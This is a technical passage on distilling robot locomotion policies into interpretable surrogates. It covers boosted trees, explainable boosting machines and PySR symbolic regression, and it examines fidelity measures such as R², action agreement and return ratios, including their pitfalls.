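Acero and Li also show a pair table from the trotting EBM for the front left hip, which takes the position and the previous command of the hind right thigh as inputs. The contribution is close to zero almost everywhere. It is positive when the thigh's command was positive while its position is negative, and negative when both signs are reversed. They compare the pattern to a signed "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If both inputs are measured from the standing posture, opposite signs mean that the thigh is far from its target, perhaps because it is carrying a load. The front left and hind right legs step together in a trot,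 so the hip may be responding to this gap between the thigh's command and position. A response simply proportional to the gap would not need a pair table, because a difference is already a sum of two one-input terms. The table therefore holds an extra response to large gaps. The main attraction of EBMs is that a person can reach this interpretation from a single picture, though it still has to be checked against the network.

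### Twelve models and a motor controller

The fitting procedures above produce models that each predict a single number. scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.GradientBoostingRegressor* accepts only one target value per state, and each model that Acero and Li show is for one joint. A surrogate for the A1 therefore needs twelve models, one per joint, and the four gaits in their study require 48 GBMs and 48 EBMs.

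These models share only their training states. In the teacher, all twelve outputs draw on the same hidden units, so coordination between the legs can be part of the computation. The GBMs for the left and right hips share no trees, and the corresponding EBMs share no tables. If the teacher moves the left and right legs in mirror image, a reader can discover this only by comparing the separate models. Where the models disagree, the cause may be an asymmetry in the teacher or an artifact of the fitting.

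Piecewise-constant outputs also drive the motors differently from a network's outputs. The command stays the same until an input crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. In the worked example, the one-tree model jumps by 0.3 radians between the second and third speeds. With the A1's stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, that is a sudden change of 6 newton-metres in torque. A hundred trees with a small learning rate make many smaller jumps instead. The motor controller already receives stepped commands, because even the teacher's command changes only every 20 milliseconds. An input that hovers around a threshold is more of a problem, because sensor noise could make the command flicker between two values. Acero and Li's GBMs and EBMs walked steadily in simulation, so the jumps were tolerable there, but we can't tell from simulation how real gearboxes and noisy sensors would respond.

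### How much there is to read

Acero and Li fitted both kinds of model with the libraries' default settings, so the defaults show roughly how large their surrogates are. They do not name the scikit-learn class they used, but it was probably `GradientBoostingRegressor`, because that class provides the tree-based importance scores they report. By default, it grows 100 trees with up to three tests on each path, so each tree has at most eight leaves. The alternative, `HistGradientBoostingRegressor`, grows up to 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each.

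The EBM settings are harder to determine because Acero and Li do not give a version number for InterpretML. Its *Releases* page lists changes to the defaults on 8 February and 16 March 2024, shortly before they published. The defaults documented after those changes allow an input up to 1,024 intervals in its own table and 64 in a pair table, and set the number of pairs to 0.9 times the number of inputs. PiML, a toolbox that includes InterpretML's EBM, has defaults of 256 intervals, 32 in pair tables, and ten pairs. These are probably the older InterpretML values, since PiML also has the cap of 5,000 boosting rounds that InterpretML raised in March 2024. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, a tuning guide that seems to describe a later version, gives five pairs per input for regression.

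For a policy with 50 inputs, these settings lead to the following upper limits:

| Surrogate | Pictures per joint | Numbers per joint | Numbers for twelve joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBM, up to 8 leaves per tree | 100 trees | 800 leaves | 9,600 |
| GBM, up to 31 leaves per tree | 100 trees | 3,100 leaves | 37,200 |
| EBM, 10 pairs | 60 curves and maps | 23,040 entries | 276,480 |
| EBM, 45 pairs | 95 curves and maps | 235,520 entries | 2,826,240 |
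| EBM, 250 pairs | 300 curves and maps | 1,075,200 entries | 12,902,400 |

The EBM figures are too high, because an input with few distinct values needs few entries. Commanded forward speed took only four values in Acero and Li's data. Even so, an EBM with 45 pairs may hold more numbers for one joint than the racing robot's entire network, which has 193,936. The number of curves and maps is a better guide to readability than the number of entries, because neighbouring entries in a table are usually similar and a person looks at the curve as a whole. With 45 pairs, a reader who wants the complete policy for one gait must look at 1,140 curves and maps. The corresponding GBM has 1,200 trees.

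The sizes look more manageable for someone who wants to recompute a single action by hand. At one step per second, the smaller GBM's 3,600 tests take an hour, plus time for the additions, and the look-ups in the EBM with 45 pairs take 19 minutes. The racing network would take more than two days. Simulatability in Lipton's sense is therefore achievable for one action, though hardly for a whole stride.

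### What each model can express

A tree can make the effect of one input depend on others by testing them along the same branch. A tree of depth $h$ can capture interactions among $h$ inputs, according to scikit-learn's guide. A default GBM with depth-3 trees is therefore a sum of functions of at most three inputs each. This makes it more similar to an EBM than the usual contrast between the two suggests. Deeper trees can capture interactions among more inputs, but they have more leaves.

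The difference in readability is larger. Each tree in a GBM corrects the sum of all the earlier ones, so a single tree, like the one Acero and Li print for the front left hip, is not a rule the robot follows. Readers have to rely on summaries, such as importance scores for each input. Acero and Li also draw partial dependence plots. For these, the software sets one input to a chosen value in every recorded state, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. The average can hide important effects that cancel out. If pitching forward raises a thigh command by 0.1 radians when the foot is down and lowers it by 0.1 radians when the foot is up, and the foot is down half the time, the curve for pitch is flat.

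An EBM needs no such summary because its curves and maps are the model. Pair terms weaken this advantage because they spread an input's influence over its own curve and every map that includes it. With 45 pairs among 50 inputs, each input appears in about two maps on average, and with 250 pairs it appears in ten. According to InterpretML's tuning guide, regression tends to be most accurate with 25 to 50 pairs per input, though this is usually too many to interpret. A policy with 50 inputs has only 1,225 possible pairs, so even 25 per input would include all of them.

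No number of pairs gives an EBM an interaction among three inputs. Suppose that the teacher adds 0.2 radians to a thigh command only when a foot is in contact, the body is pitching forward and the commanded speed is high. If the three conditions are independent and each holds in a share $q$ of the states, the best possible sum of one-input and two-input terms adds

$$0.2\,\bigl(1 - (1-q)^3\bigr)$$

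radians when all three hold. For $q = 0.5$ this is 0.175, which is nearly right. For $q = 0.1$ it is only 0.054, about a quarter of the correction. The EBM cannot raise the command further in those states without also raising it in the much more common states where only two of the conditions hold. All three hold together in one state in a thousand, so the R² for the whole dataset would barely register the error, even if the correction is what keeps the robot upright.

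A tree of depth 3 can represent this rule exactly, with one test per condition and 0.2 in the last leaf. It is less certain that a GBM would learn it. Acero and Li had about 24,000 training states per gait, and the correction would appear in 24 of them. At scikit-learn's default learning rate of 0.1, about 22 of the 100 trees would have to fit the rule to recover 90 per cent of it, but the same trees are also needed to reduce larger errors elsewhere. A GBM has greater expressive power, but its default settings may leave much of that power unused on rare events.

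InterpretML can include a three-input interaction in an EBM if the user specifies the three inputs. Another way to handle interactions is to divide the data before fitting. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) sorted 5,000 states of a simulated running robot into ten phases, such as landing on the front leg, and fitted separate EBMs with one-input terms to each phase. An input can then matter in one phase and not in the next without any pair term. In the thigh example, a separate model for states with the foot on the ground would need only a pair term for pitch and speed.

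This did not make the fit especially close. R² ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 across phases and was lowest when the front leg landed. Yasui and colleagues attribute the poorer fits to the additive model being too smooth to follow the sharp forces of impact. They may be right, but they report no fit with pair terms or with a GBM, so missing interactions within a phase could explain the result just as well. Each phase also contains only 251 to 764 states, which isn't much for seventeen inputs.

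Outside locomotion, Bruninx and colleagues (2026) used an EBM as a surrogate policy for a wind farm, and its costs rose when they cut it down to the terms an expert could justify. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) proposes a different kind of surrogate, on the grounds that common ones tend to grow too large to interpret. It argues that a policy's complexity is hard to estimate in advance, and that a policy may be simple over large regions and complicated in a few places. Boosting partly adapts to this, because new trees mostly correct the regions where the residuals are still large. But the engineer has to choose the tree depth or the number of pairs before knowing where the policy is complicated.

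## Fitting formulas by symbolic regression

Showing an EBM for one joint can take dozens of plots, whereas a short formula fits on a line. In ordinary regression, an engineer chooses the form of an equation, such as a weighted sum, and the software finds the numbers in it. In symbolic regression, the software searches for the form as well.

### Formulas as trees

The software stores each formula as a tree. Take $0.8 \cdot \sin(x_1) + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two of the robot's observations:

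```
        +
       / \
      ×   x2
     / \
  0.8   sin
         |
         x1
```

Every operator, input and constant is a node, so this formula has six. Acero and Li used PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer, which by default measures a formula's complexity by counting its nodes, though users can weight nodes differently. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, Cranmer (2023) argues that the simplest formula is the one its user finds easiest to interpret, and that this depends on the field. The node count is only a rough guide to readability. The formula $\sin(\sin(\sin(x_1) + x_2))$ also has six nodes, but it is much harder to see how its output depends on $x_1$.

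### Genetic search

PySR starts with several populations of random three-node formulas, such as $3.2 + x_1$. PySR's *API Reference* lists the current defaults as 31 populations of 27 formulas each. The program draws 15 formulas at random from a population and nearly always picks the best of them as a parent. It copies the parent, changes the copy at random, and replaces the oldest formula in the population with the result. Replacing the oldest formula instead of the worst prevents the population from settling too soon on variants of one early success.

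Most changes are mutations, which alter a single tree. A mutation might turn the sine in the example into a tanh, swap $x_2$ for $x_7$, or add a node. In a crossover, two formulas exchange branches. If $0.8 \cdot \sin(x_1) + x_2$ and $x_3 \cdot x_4 - 0.5$ exchange $\sin(x_1)$ for $x_3 \cdot x_4$, the results are $0.8 \cdot x_3 \cdot x_4 + x_2$ and $\sin(x_1) - 0.5$.

Random changes would take a long time to arrive at a constant like 0.8, so after a round of evolution, PySR tunes the constants with BFGS, a standard method that follows the slope of the error downhill. PySR also simplifies the formulas algebraically, but only occasionally, because some useful formulas evolve from ones that look pointless. Cranmer's example is $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$, which simplifies to zero but can become $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$ through a single mutation. At the end of each iteration, some formulas migrate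 between populations.

Longer formulas can nearly always fit the data a little better, so the search needs something to hold them back. The traditional method adds a fixed penalty per node to the error. PySR instead uses a penalty that depends on how common each complexity has recently been:

$$\ell(E) = \ell_{\text{pred}}(E) \cdot \exp\bigl(\text{frecency}[C(E)]\bigr) .$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error of formula $E$, $C(E)$ is its complexity, and "frecency" combines how often and how recently formulas of that complexity have appeared. If the populations fill with 40-node formulas, all 40-node formulas get a worse score and the search spreads to other lengths. This helps when a search has settled on the wrong form and can make only small improvements to it, because short formulas with a different form remain candidates.

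### Choosing from the list

PySR returns the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. Suppose it returns this list for one joint (the errors are made up):

| Complexity | Formula | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_2$ | 0.400 | |
| 3 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.200 | 0.35 |
| 4 | $\sin(x_1) + x_2$ | 0.030 | 1.90 |
| 6 | $0.8 \cdot \sin(x_1) + x_2$ | 0.004 | 1.01 |
| 10 | $0.8 \cdot \sin(x_1) + x_2 + 0.1 \cdot x_3$ | 0.003 | 0.07 |

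The score measures how much each added node reduces the logarithm of the error:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln L_{\text{previous}} - \ln L}{C - C_{\text{previous}}} ,$$

where $L$ is a formula's error and "previous" refers to the row above. For the six-node formula this is $\ln(0.030/0.004)/2 \approx 1.01$.

PySR offers three rules for choosing a formula. "Accuracy" takes the formula with the lowest error, which has ten nodes here. "Score" takes the one with the highest score, which has four nodes and an error ten times as large. The default, "best", takes the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is less than 1.5 times the lowest. That limit is 0.0045 here, so only the last two rows qualify, and the rule picks the formula with six nodes.

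The default selection rule suits a scientist looking for a law, but a robot's controller may need the accuracy that the rule gives up. Acero and Li kept PySR's defaults except for the settings they report. If they also kept the default selection rule, their surrogates may have been less accurate than other formulas in the same lists. For trotting, their formulas left about 27 per cent of the variance in the teacher's actions unexplained. The most accurate formulas could have left as little as 18 per cent, which would raise R² from 0.73 to 0.82, still well below the boosted models.

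### Settings for the A1

After trying various combinations, Acero and Li allowed four functions of one argument (sine, tanh, square and cube) and three operators (plus, minus and times) in the formulas. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. They capped complexity at 90, three times PySR's current default, and ran 20 iterations per fit, a fifth of the current default.

They also mention a "maximum operator complexity" of 4 without explaining it. It probably means the expression inside a sine, tanh, square or cube can have at most four nodes, since PySR has an option for such limits. The limit can't apply to every operator, because then no formula could have more than nine nodes.

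Acero and Li write that "each policy has up to 90 terms", which could mean 90 for each joint or 90 for all twelve together. The cap almost certainly applies to each joint, because PySR's size limit applies to one equation, and the search function in SymbolicRegression.jl, the library that does PySR's computing, models one output at a time. That would allow up to 1,080 nodes for a gait, whereas a shared cap would allow an average of 7.5 per joint.

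Even 90 nodes per joint is a tight limit. A weighted sum of $k$ inputs plus a constant takes $4k + 1$ nodes, because each input needs a weight, a times sign and a plus sign. A 90-node formula can therefore include at most 22 inputs this way. A linear model of all 50 or so inputs would take about 201 nodes, so the search could not have returned one.

The formulas had R² values between 0.66 and 0.73 and could not keep the robot walking by themselves. Acero and Li suggest that more iterations might help but would take a lot of time. Their algorithm refits the surrogate after each of the 30 episodes, so twelve joints require 360 searches per gait. By default, PySR starts each search afresh from random three-node formulas.

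### Why walking is hard for the search

With more inputs, there are many more formulas to search. Take formulas that combine five inputs, counting repeats, with plus, minus and times. There are 14 ways to arrange the tree, $3^4 = 81$ ways to choose the operators, and $n^5$ ways to fill in the inputs if the robot has $n$ of them. That makes about 36,000 formulas with two inputs and 350 billion with 50, counting equivalent ones separately. Mutation doesn't help much with finding the right inputs. Under PySR's current defaults, only about 1 per cent of mutations swap one input for another, and the replacement is random.

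Symbolic regression can work well on robots when there are few inputs. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Robotic Friction Learning via Symbolic Regression*, used PySR and two other programs to model friction in two joints of an industrial arm. In their simplest test, the only inputs were the joint's velocity and its sign. Each search took under two minutes, and all three programs beat the standard friction model. For one joint, a formula with a complexity of 22 had an average error of 0.037 newton-metres, compared with 0.134 for a version of the standard model with a complexity of 40.

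Scholl and colleagues supplied the sign of the velocity because they knew that friction changes abruptly when a joint reverses. A walking robot undergoes similar abrupt changes whenever a foot lands or lifts off. Acero and Li's operators all produce smooth curves, so a short formula built from them cannot easily reproduce a sudden change in the teacher's command. A steep curve such as $\tanh(20 \cdot (x - 0.1))$ approximates a switch, but the expression inside it has five nodes, one more than the probable limit. A formula could also use the inputs that mark the last pose reached. If $m$ is 1 in one phase of the gait and 0 in the other, then $A + m \cdot B$ gives a different command in each phase, but both expressions have to fit into the 90 nodes. PySR also accepts user-defined operators, so an engineer could add an explicit if-then switch.

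Having twelve joints makes failure more likely because each joint needs its own successful search. If every search had a 90 per cent chance of finding an adequate formula, all twelve would succeed only 28 per cent of the time. A bad formula for one knee may be enough to make the robot fall. Like the boosted models, the twelve formulas share nothing, so if the diagonal legs of a trotting robot follow the same rule, the software has to find it twice.

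Finally, the squared error does not measure whether the robot stays upright. Suppose a sideways lean grows by 5 per cent per control step unless the hips correct it. The teacher's hip command is a regular swing with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, plus a correction of 0.1 times the lean. If the lean has a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, the correction accounts for only about 0.06 per cent of the command's variance. It adds four nodes to the formula and hardly reduces the error, so the search gains little by keeping it. But without the correction, the lean doubles every 14 steps, or about 0.28 seconds. *S-REINFORCE* (Dutta, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an objective mismatch, since the training rewards imitation but the user wants performance.

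Boosted models minimise the same error, but they probably fit closely enough to retain more of these corrections. Their outputs are also less extreme outside the training data, where a tree's output stays constant. A cubic term becomes eight times as large when its input doubles, so a formula containing one may produce its most extreme commands when the robot is already in trouble.

### Fewer inputs

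None of the studies that propose the following remedies tested them on a legged robot. The simplest remedy is to reduce the number of inputs before the search. PySR has an option, off by default, that uses a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to pick the $k$ most useful inputs. Cutting 50 inputs to 10 would reduce the number of five-input formulas by a factor of 3,125. But the forest selects inputs that explain a lot of variance, so it may well discard the lean angle in the example above.

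Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the raw inputs with a few named quantities. Their system, DeRAN, distils policies that manage 5G mobile networks. In one task, a teacher trained with PPO divides radio capacity among three kinds of traffic, using 12 types of measurement. Experts define four concepts, such as channel quality, and specify which measurements belong to each. Small neural networks learn to turn those measurements into a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. DeRAN then fits a separate formula for each kind of traffic, with a search in which a neural network writes candidate formulas and learns from how well they match the teacher. For traffic that cannot tolerate delay, one result was

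$$z = 1.74\,c_1 + 1.26\,c_1^2 + 0.62\,c_1 c_2 - 0.74\,c_3 ,$$

where $c_1$ is the strain on that traffic, $c_2$ the load on the network and $c_3$ the channel quality. The squared term means that the claim on capacity grows faster as the strain increases.

DeRAN earned 78 per cent of the teacher's reward on this task. When Lu and colleagues ran the search on the raw measurements instead of the concepts, it earned only 58 per cent, which is good evidence that the number and choice of inputs matter. The search itself contributed less, since a plain weighted sum of the four concepts earned 74 per cent. Without its two safety mechanisms, which correct or replace doubtful actions, DeRAN earned 62 per cent. On a second task, deciding when a phone should switch to another cell, DeRAN produced if-then rules instead of formulas and earned 87 per cent.

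Lu and colleagues fit each action dimension separately because a joint search would have far too many candidates. PySR also fits each output separately, so Acero and Li's formulas had the same advantage. But DeRAN has a correction step that makes the three shares of capacity add up properly, whereas there is no similarly simple rule for checking whether twelve joint commands make a good stride.

The policy is also only partly readable, because the formula maps concepts to actions but small neural networks still compute the concepts. An engineer working on a quadruped could avoid these networks by choosing concepts that need only arithmetic, such as the difference between a joint's previous command and its current angle.

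### Refitting the constants on return

Another remedy deals with the objective mismatch. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, first trained a network and used PySR to fit formulas to its actions. They then kept the form of each formula and used CMA-ES to adjust its constants to maximise the return. CMA-ES draws many sets of constants from a bell-shaped distribution, tries each in simulation, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets that did best. It needs no gradients, so it works for any formula the software can run.

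The tasks were to swing up a pendulum and to swing up a pole on a moving cart. Cyranka and colleagues report that regression alone did not produce controllers with returns comparable to the networks', but that the refitted formulas reached a similar average return. The formulas were less robust than the networks and kept failing from more starting states.

Their states came from the teacher's replay buffer, which stores experience from training. Such a buffer usually includes clumsy early attempts as well as good behaviour, so it covers recovery better than a record of the finished teacher's behaviour. PPO doesn't keep a replay buffer, so an engineer with a PPO teacher would need DAgger or something similar to collect such states.

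On the A1, twelve formulas with 22 weights and a constant each would have 276 numbers to adjust, far more than for a pendulum, but fast parallel simulation makes it worth trying. Refitting could strengthen a correction that the regression had made too weak, but it can't add an input that the formula lacks. Refitting also makes the formula a poorer guide to the teacher, because the engineer no longer chooses the constants to match the teacher's actions.

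### Fitting formulas during training

Dutta and colleagues fit formulas while the network is still learning. Their algorithm, S-REINFORCE, extends REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. From episode 400 onwards, a genetic search fits formulas to the network's action probabilities every ten episodes, using the states of the latest episode. Between episodes 500 and 1,800, the formula also chooses the actions in every tenth episode. The network learns from those episodes too, with each action weighted by

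$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi_{\text{sym}}(a \mid s)} ,$$

the network's probability for the action divided by the formula's. This importance weight corrects for the fact that the network did not choose the action.

| Task | S-REINFORCE | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 198 | 189 |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | −110 | −162 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −275 | −295 |

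These rewards are averages over five runs after 2,000 episodes. In the landing task, the difference between the methods is much smaller than the spread between runs, and neither method had learned to land. The rewards also reflect the performance of the whole algorithm, and Dutta and colleagues do not clearly report how well the formulas control anything by themselves. The formula for the pole is easy to read, though. The probability of pushing left is $0.52 - 2\theta - 0.595\,\omega$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\omega$ its angular velocity, so the cart tends to move in the direction the pole is falling.

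A fourth task, designing molecules, used 1,024 inputs and 45 separate formulas. The maximum average reward was 9.5, compared with 9.2 without formulas. The formulas for this task are hard to interpret. They contain many cosines of inputs that can only be 0 or 1, so each cosine is a needlessly complicated way to write one of two numbers.

S-REINFORCE still fits the formula to the network's outputs, so the objective mismatch remains. Its possible benefit is that the network trains on some of the states that the formula leads to and can learn to handle them. The method would take considerable computation for a walking robot, since fitting a formula for each of twelve joints every ten updates would require 1,800 searches over a PPO run of 1,500 updates.

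### Using a transformer as the distiller

Search time limits most of these methods. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, replace the search with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It takes 64 examples of inputs and actions and outputs a formula symbol by symbol. To train it, they generated 450,100 random formulas and computed their outputs on random inputs, so the transformer needed no examples of real policies.

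They tested the transformer on simulated creatures that graze on a grid. Each creature has a small neural network with 11 inputs, such as the amount of grass in each direction, and five possible actions. For 243 of these networks, the transformer took 0.63 or 4.08 seconds each, depending on how many candidate formulas it kept while writing. In both settings, its formulas matched the networks' actions more often, on average, than those from a genetic search (not PySR) that ran for 45 minutes. Training the transformer took more than a day on one high-end graphics processor, but it only has to be done once.

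One formula from a preliminary experiment agreed with its network on about 99 per cent of 512 test inputs. Under this formula, the creature moves left, up or right, wherever there is most grass, unless its age is a larger number than all three grass values, in which case it moves down. The test inputs were random, so the 99 per cent may not hold for the situations the creature actually meets.

Fast fitting would help with DAgger, which needs a new fit after every round. But a transformer for the A1 would have to handle about 50 inputs and continuous commands with finely tuned constants, whereas the grid formulas had at most 30 symbols and used only constants from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A transformer could more easily suggest starting points for PySR, which accepts initial guesses and can improve them by evolution and constant fitting.

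## Measuring how closely the surrogate matches the network

A surrogate can match the teacher's actions closely but control the robot badly, or match them poorly but control it well. A fidelity score may also look excellent even though a model that cannot take a single step would score almost as well.

### Counting identical actions

When a teacher picks from a short list of actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, the simplest measure is the share of states in which the surrogate picks the same one. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use this as their fidelity score:

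$$F = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf 1\bigl(\hat\pi(s) = \pi^*(s)\bigr) ,$$

where $S$ is the set of test states. The score depends heavily on how much the teacher's actions vary. One of their teachers for the video game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout, so every surrogate matched it trivially, and Qian and colleagues rightly disregard that case. The score also counts a harmless disagreement and a fatal one alike.

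A high share of identical actions guarantees very little about return. According to a theorem in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), a surrogate that disagrees with its teacher in a share $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's states loses at most

$$\frac{2 R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the discounted return, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. But no policy can lose more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in any case, so the theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the surrogate would have to agree in more than 99 per cent of states.

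Joint targets almost never match exactly, so an engineer can instead count the states in which the surrogate's and the network's commands differ by at most, say, 0.05 radians, or measure the average size of the error.

"Fidelity" can also refer to how much an agent's performance drops when researchers perturb the inputs or moments that an explanation marks as critical, a common test that Cheng and colleagues describe. Scores from that test are not comparable with the ones here.

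### From R² to newton-metres

Mean squared error is the average of $(\hat a_i - a_i)^2$ over the test states, and its square root is a typical error in the units of the action. Many controllers multiply the network's output by a scale factor before adding it to the default joint angles, so the error depends on whether it is measured before or after scaling. With a factor of 0.25, the mean squared error of the raw outputs is 16 times that of the scaled outputs, which are in radians. R² is the same either way because the scale factor cancels out.

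R² is harder to picture, but it converts easily. The mean squared error divided by the variance of the teacher's actions is $1 - R^2$, so the typical error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times their standard deviation. The PD controller then turns an error in the target into an error in torque. In a given state, the joint's angle and velocity are the same whichever policy chooses the target, so everything else in the PD formula cancels:

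$$\Delta\tau = K_p\,\Delta q_{\text{des}} .$$

With the A1's stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian and a joint target whose standard deviation is 0.2 radians, the errors are as follows:

| R² | Typical error, as a share of the standard deviation | In radians | In newton-metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.020 | 0.4 |
| 0.97 | 17% | 0.035 | 0.7 |
| 0.94 | 24% | 0.049 | 1.0 |
| 0.68 | 57% | 0.113 | 2.3 |

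Acero and Li's boosted trees for walking had an R² of about 0.97, and their formulas about 0.68. At an R² of 0.68, the typical error is still more than half the standard deviation of the network's output. For a joint that has to hold 4 newton-metres, an error of 2.3 is large.

Shuffling the recorded states would leave both mean squared error and R² unchanged, but the order of the errors strongly affects how a robot moves. An error that keeps the same sign for a whole stride can leave a foot too low, while one that changes sign every 20 milliseconds has less effect on the leg's path but makes the motor jerk. The decision tree that Al-Tamari and Kadour trained to balance a pole has the second kind of error. In their plot, its forces follow the teacher's closely but switch rapidly back and forth where the teacher's change smoothly.

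### Repeating the last action

A walking robot's joint commands usually change only a little from one control step to the next. A model that simply repeats the previous command may therefore score well. Suppose the commands for one joint have variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between each command and the one before it is $\rho$. The mean squared error of repeating the last command is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(a_t - a_{t-1})^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2 ,$$

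and dividing by the variance gives

$$R^2 = 1 - 2(1-\rho) = 2\rho - 1 .$$

For a sine wave of frequency $f$ sampled $f_s$ times a second, the correlation between consecutive samples is $\rho = \cos(2\pi f/f_s)$. If a joint swings twice a second under a 50 Hz controller, $\rho$ is 0.969, and predicting each command by repeating the last one gives an R² of about 0.94. The R² is 0.98 at one swing per second and 0.75 at four.

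This model cannot make the robot walk. In the recorded data, the previous command comes from a robot that is already walking, so the model appears to follow one step behind. When the model controls the robot, the previous command is its own, so it repeats its first command forever and the robot freezes in one pose.

Trained models can develop a milder form of this fault. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls it the copycat problem and shows that it occurs in several environments. A typical case, from *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), is a car that keeps driving when a pedestrian appears, because driving on was nearly always right in the training data. Held-out data do not expose the fault, because driving on is nearly always right there too. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation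 Learning* (2021), policies that received past observations had lower errors on training and validation data than policies that received only the current one, but performed poorly when they acted. Removing past actions from the inputs may not fix the problem, because a model can often infer them from the other observations.

A high R² on a smooth gait therefore needs the score of this baseline beside it. If a surrogate scores 0.97 and repeating the last command scores 0.94, the surrogate has removed half of the squared error that the baseline leaves:

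$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.97}{1 - 0.94} = 0.5 .$$

That is a real improvement, but much less impressive than "97 per cent of the variance".

Acero and Li report no such baseline, although it would be quick to compute from the data and the previous command was the most important input for most joints in their boosted trees. Their data were probably less predictable than the sine wave, which is only an illustration. A formula with a single node can repeat the previous command, and PySR would probably have found it if it had scored 0.94. The most accurate formulas it found for trotting can have scored no more than about 0.82, so repeating the previous command probably scored no higher on the formulas' data. Each kind of surrogate helped to generate its own data, and the boosted trees made smaller errors than the formulas, so the previous commands in their data were probably closer to the teacher's and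 a better guide to the next command.

### Comparing returns and whole walks

The ratio of the surrogate's return to the teacher's measures how well the surrogate does the task, but it depends on where the reward has its zero. If the teacher earns 100 and the surrogate 80, the ratio is 80 per cent. If the designer then adds a bonus of 1 for each of 1,000 steps that the robot stays upright, and neither policy falls, the returns become 1,100 and 1,080. The ratio rises to 98 per cent, although both policies walk exactly as before. The ratio can also take absurd values, such as the −1,471 per cent that Qian and colleagues report for a linear surrogate that crashed the lander in a simulated lunar landing. The scale that Kohler and colleagues use at least has a meaningful zero, because it puts random actions at 0 and the teacher at 1.

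A PPO teacher's return may depend on whether it samples its actions, as in training, or always takes the most probable one. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* notes that always taking the most probable action can work better or worse than sampling. A surrogate fitted to the most probable actions has no sampling noise, so it might beat a sampling teacher for that reason alone. The fair comparison is with a teacher that doesn't sample.

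Two different gaits can earn the same return, which is a reason to compare the gaits directly. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, treat a surrogate as equivalent to its teacher if both produce equivalent trajectories from the same starting state. They concede that matching behaviour does not prove matching internal processes, and that any real test covers only a finite number of runs.

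Comparing trajectories at each time step is too strict for walking. Suppose the surrogate reproduces the teacher's gait perfectly but a quarter of a cycle late. If the joint angles follow sine waves, the mean squared difference is twice their variance, and R² is −1. A robot standing still in the average pose would score 0. A better comparison uses features that don't depend on exact timing, such as stride frequency, the order of footfalls, body height and the range of each joint. It can still miss differences in features that nobody thought to measure.

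### High fidelity with a poor return, and the reverse

Liu and colleagues tested their surrogates in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with three or eight marines on each side. They fitted decision trees with DAgger, VIPER and their own method, FIPE. They also used FIPE to fit a nearest-neighbours model, which copies the teacher's action from the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between actions. Agreement is the share of the teacher's states in which the surrogate outputs the same action as the teacher.

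| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 marines | Win rate, 3 marines | Agreement, 8 marines | Win rate, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 0.717 | 0.772 | 0.767 | 0.228 |
| VIPER, tree | 0.660 | 0.778 | 0.765 | 0.007 |
| FIPE, tree | 0.893 | 0.877 | 0.791 | 0.240 |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.774 | 0.643 |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 0.903 | 0.862 | 0.769 | 0.788 |

With eight marines, the surrogates hardly differ in their agreement with the network, but their win rates range from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent. VIPER's tree and the support vector machine differ by only 0.004 in agreement, yet one almost always loses and the other usually wins. The surrogate with the highest agreement loses about three battles in four.

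Part of the reason is probably that the surrogates' mistakes lead to situations the teacher never gets into, where nobody measured agreement. The number of marines may also matter. If the score counts each marine's action separately and mistakes are independent, 77 per cent agreement means all eight marines act as the teacher would in 12 per cent of steps ($0.77^8$). A robot with twelve joints has the same problem.

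Surrogates can also perform well with low fidelity. For one of Qian and colleagues' lunar-landing teachers, a decision tree agreed in 78 per cent of states and earned 46 per cent of the teacher's return. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, agreed in only 73 per cent but earned 198 per cent. That teacher was weak, so its return was easy to double. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) had earlier found both kinds of mismatch in Atari games. A surrogate with 82.9 per cent agreement performed poorly, while one with 54.7 per cent beat its teacher. They had fitted these surrogates to only 36 and 153 states chosen near the boundaries between actions, so the low agreement is not surprising.

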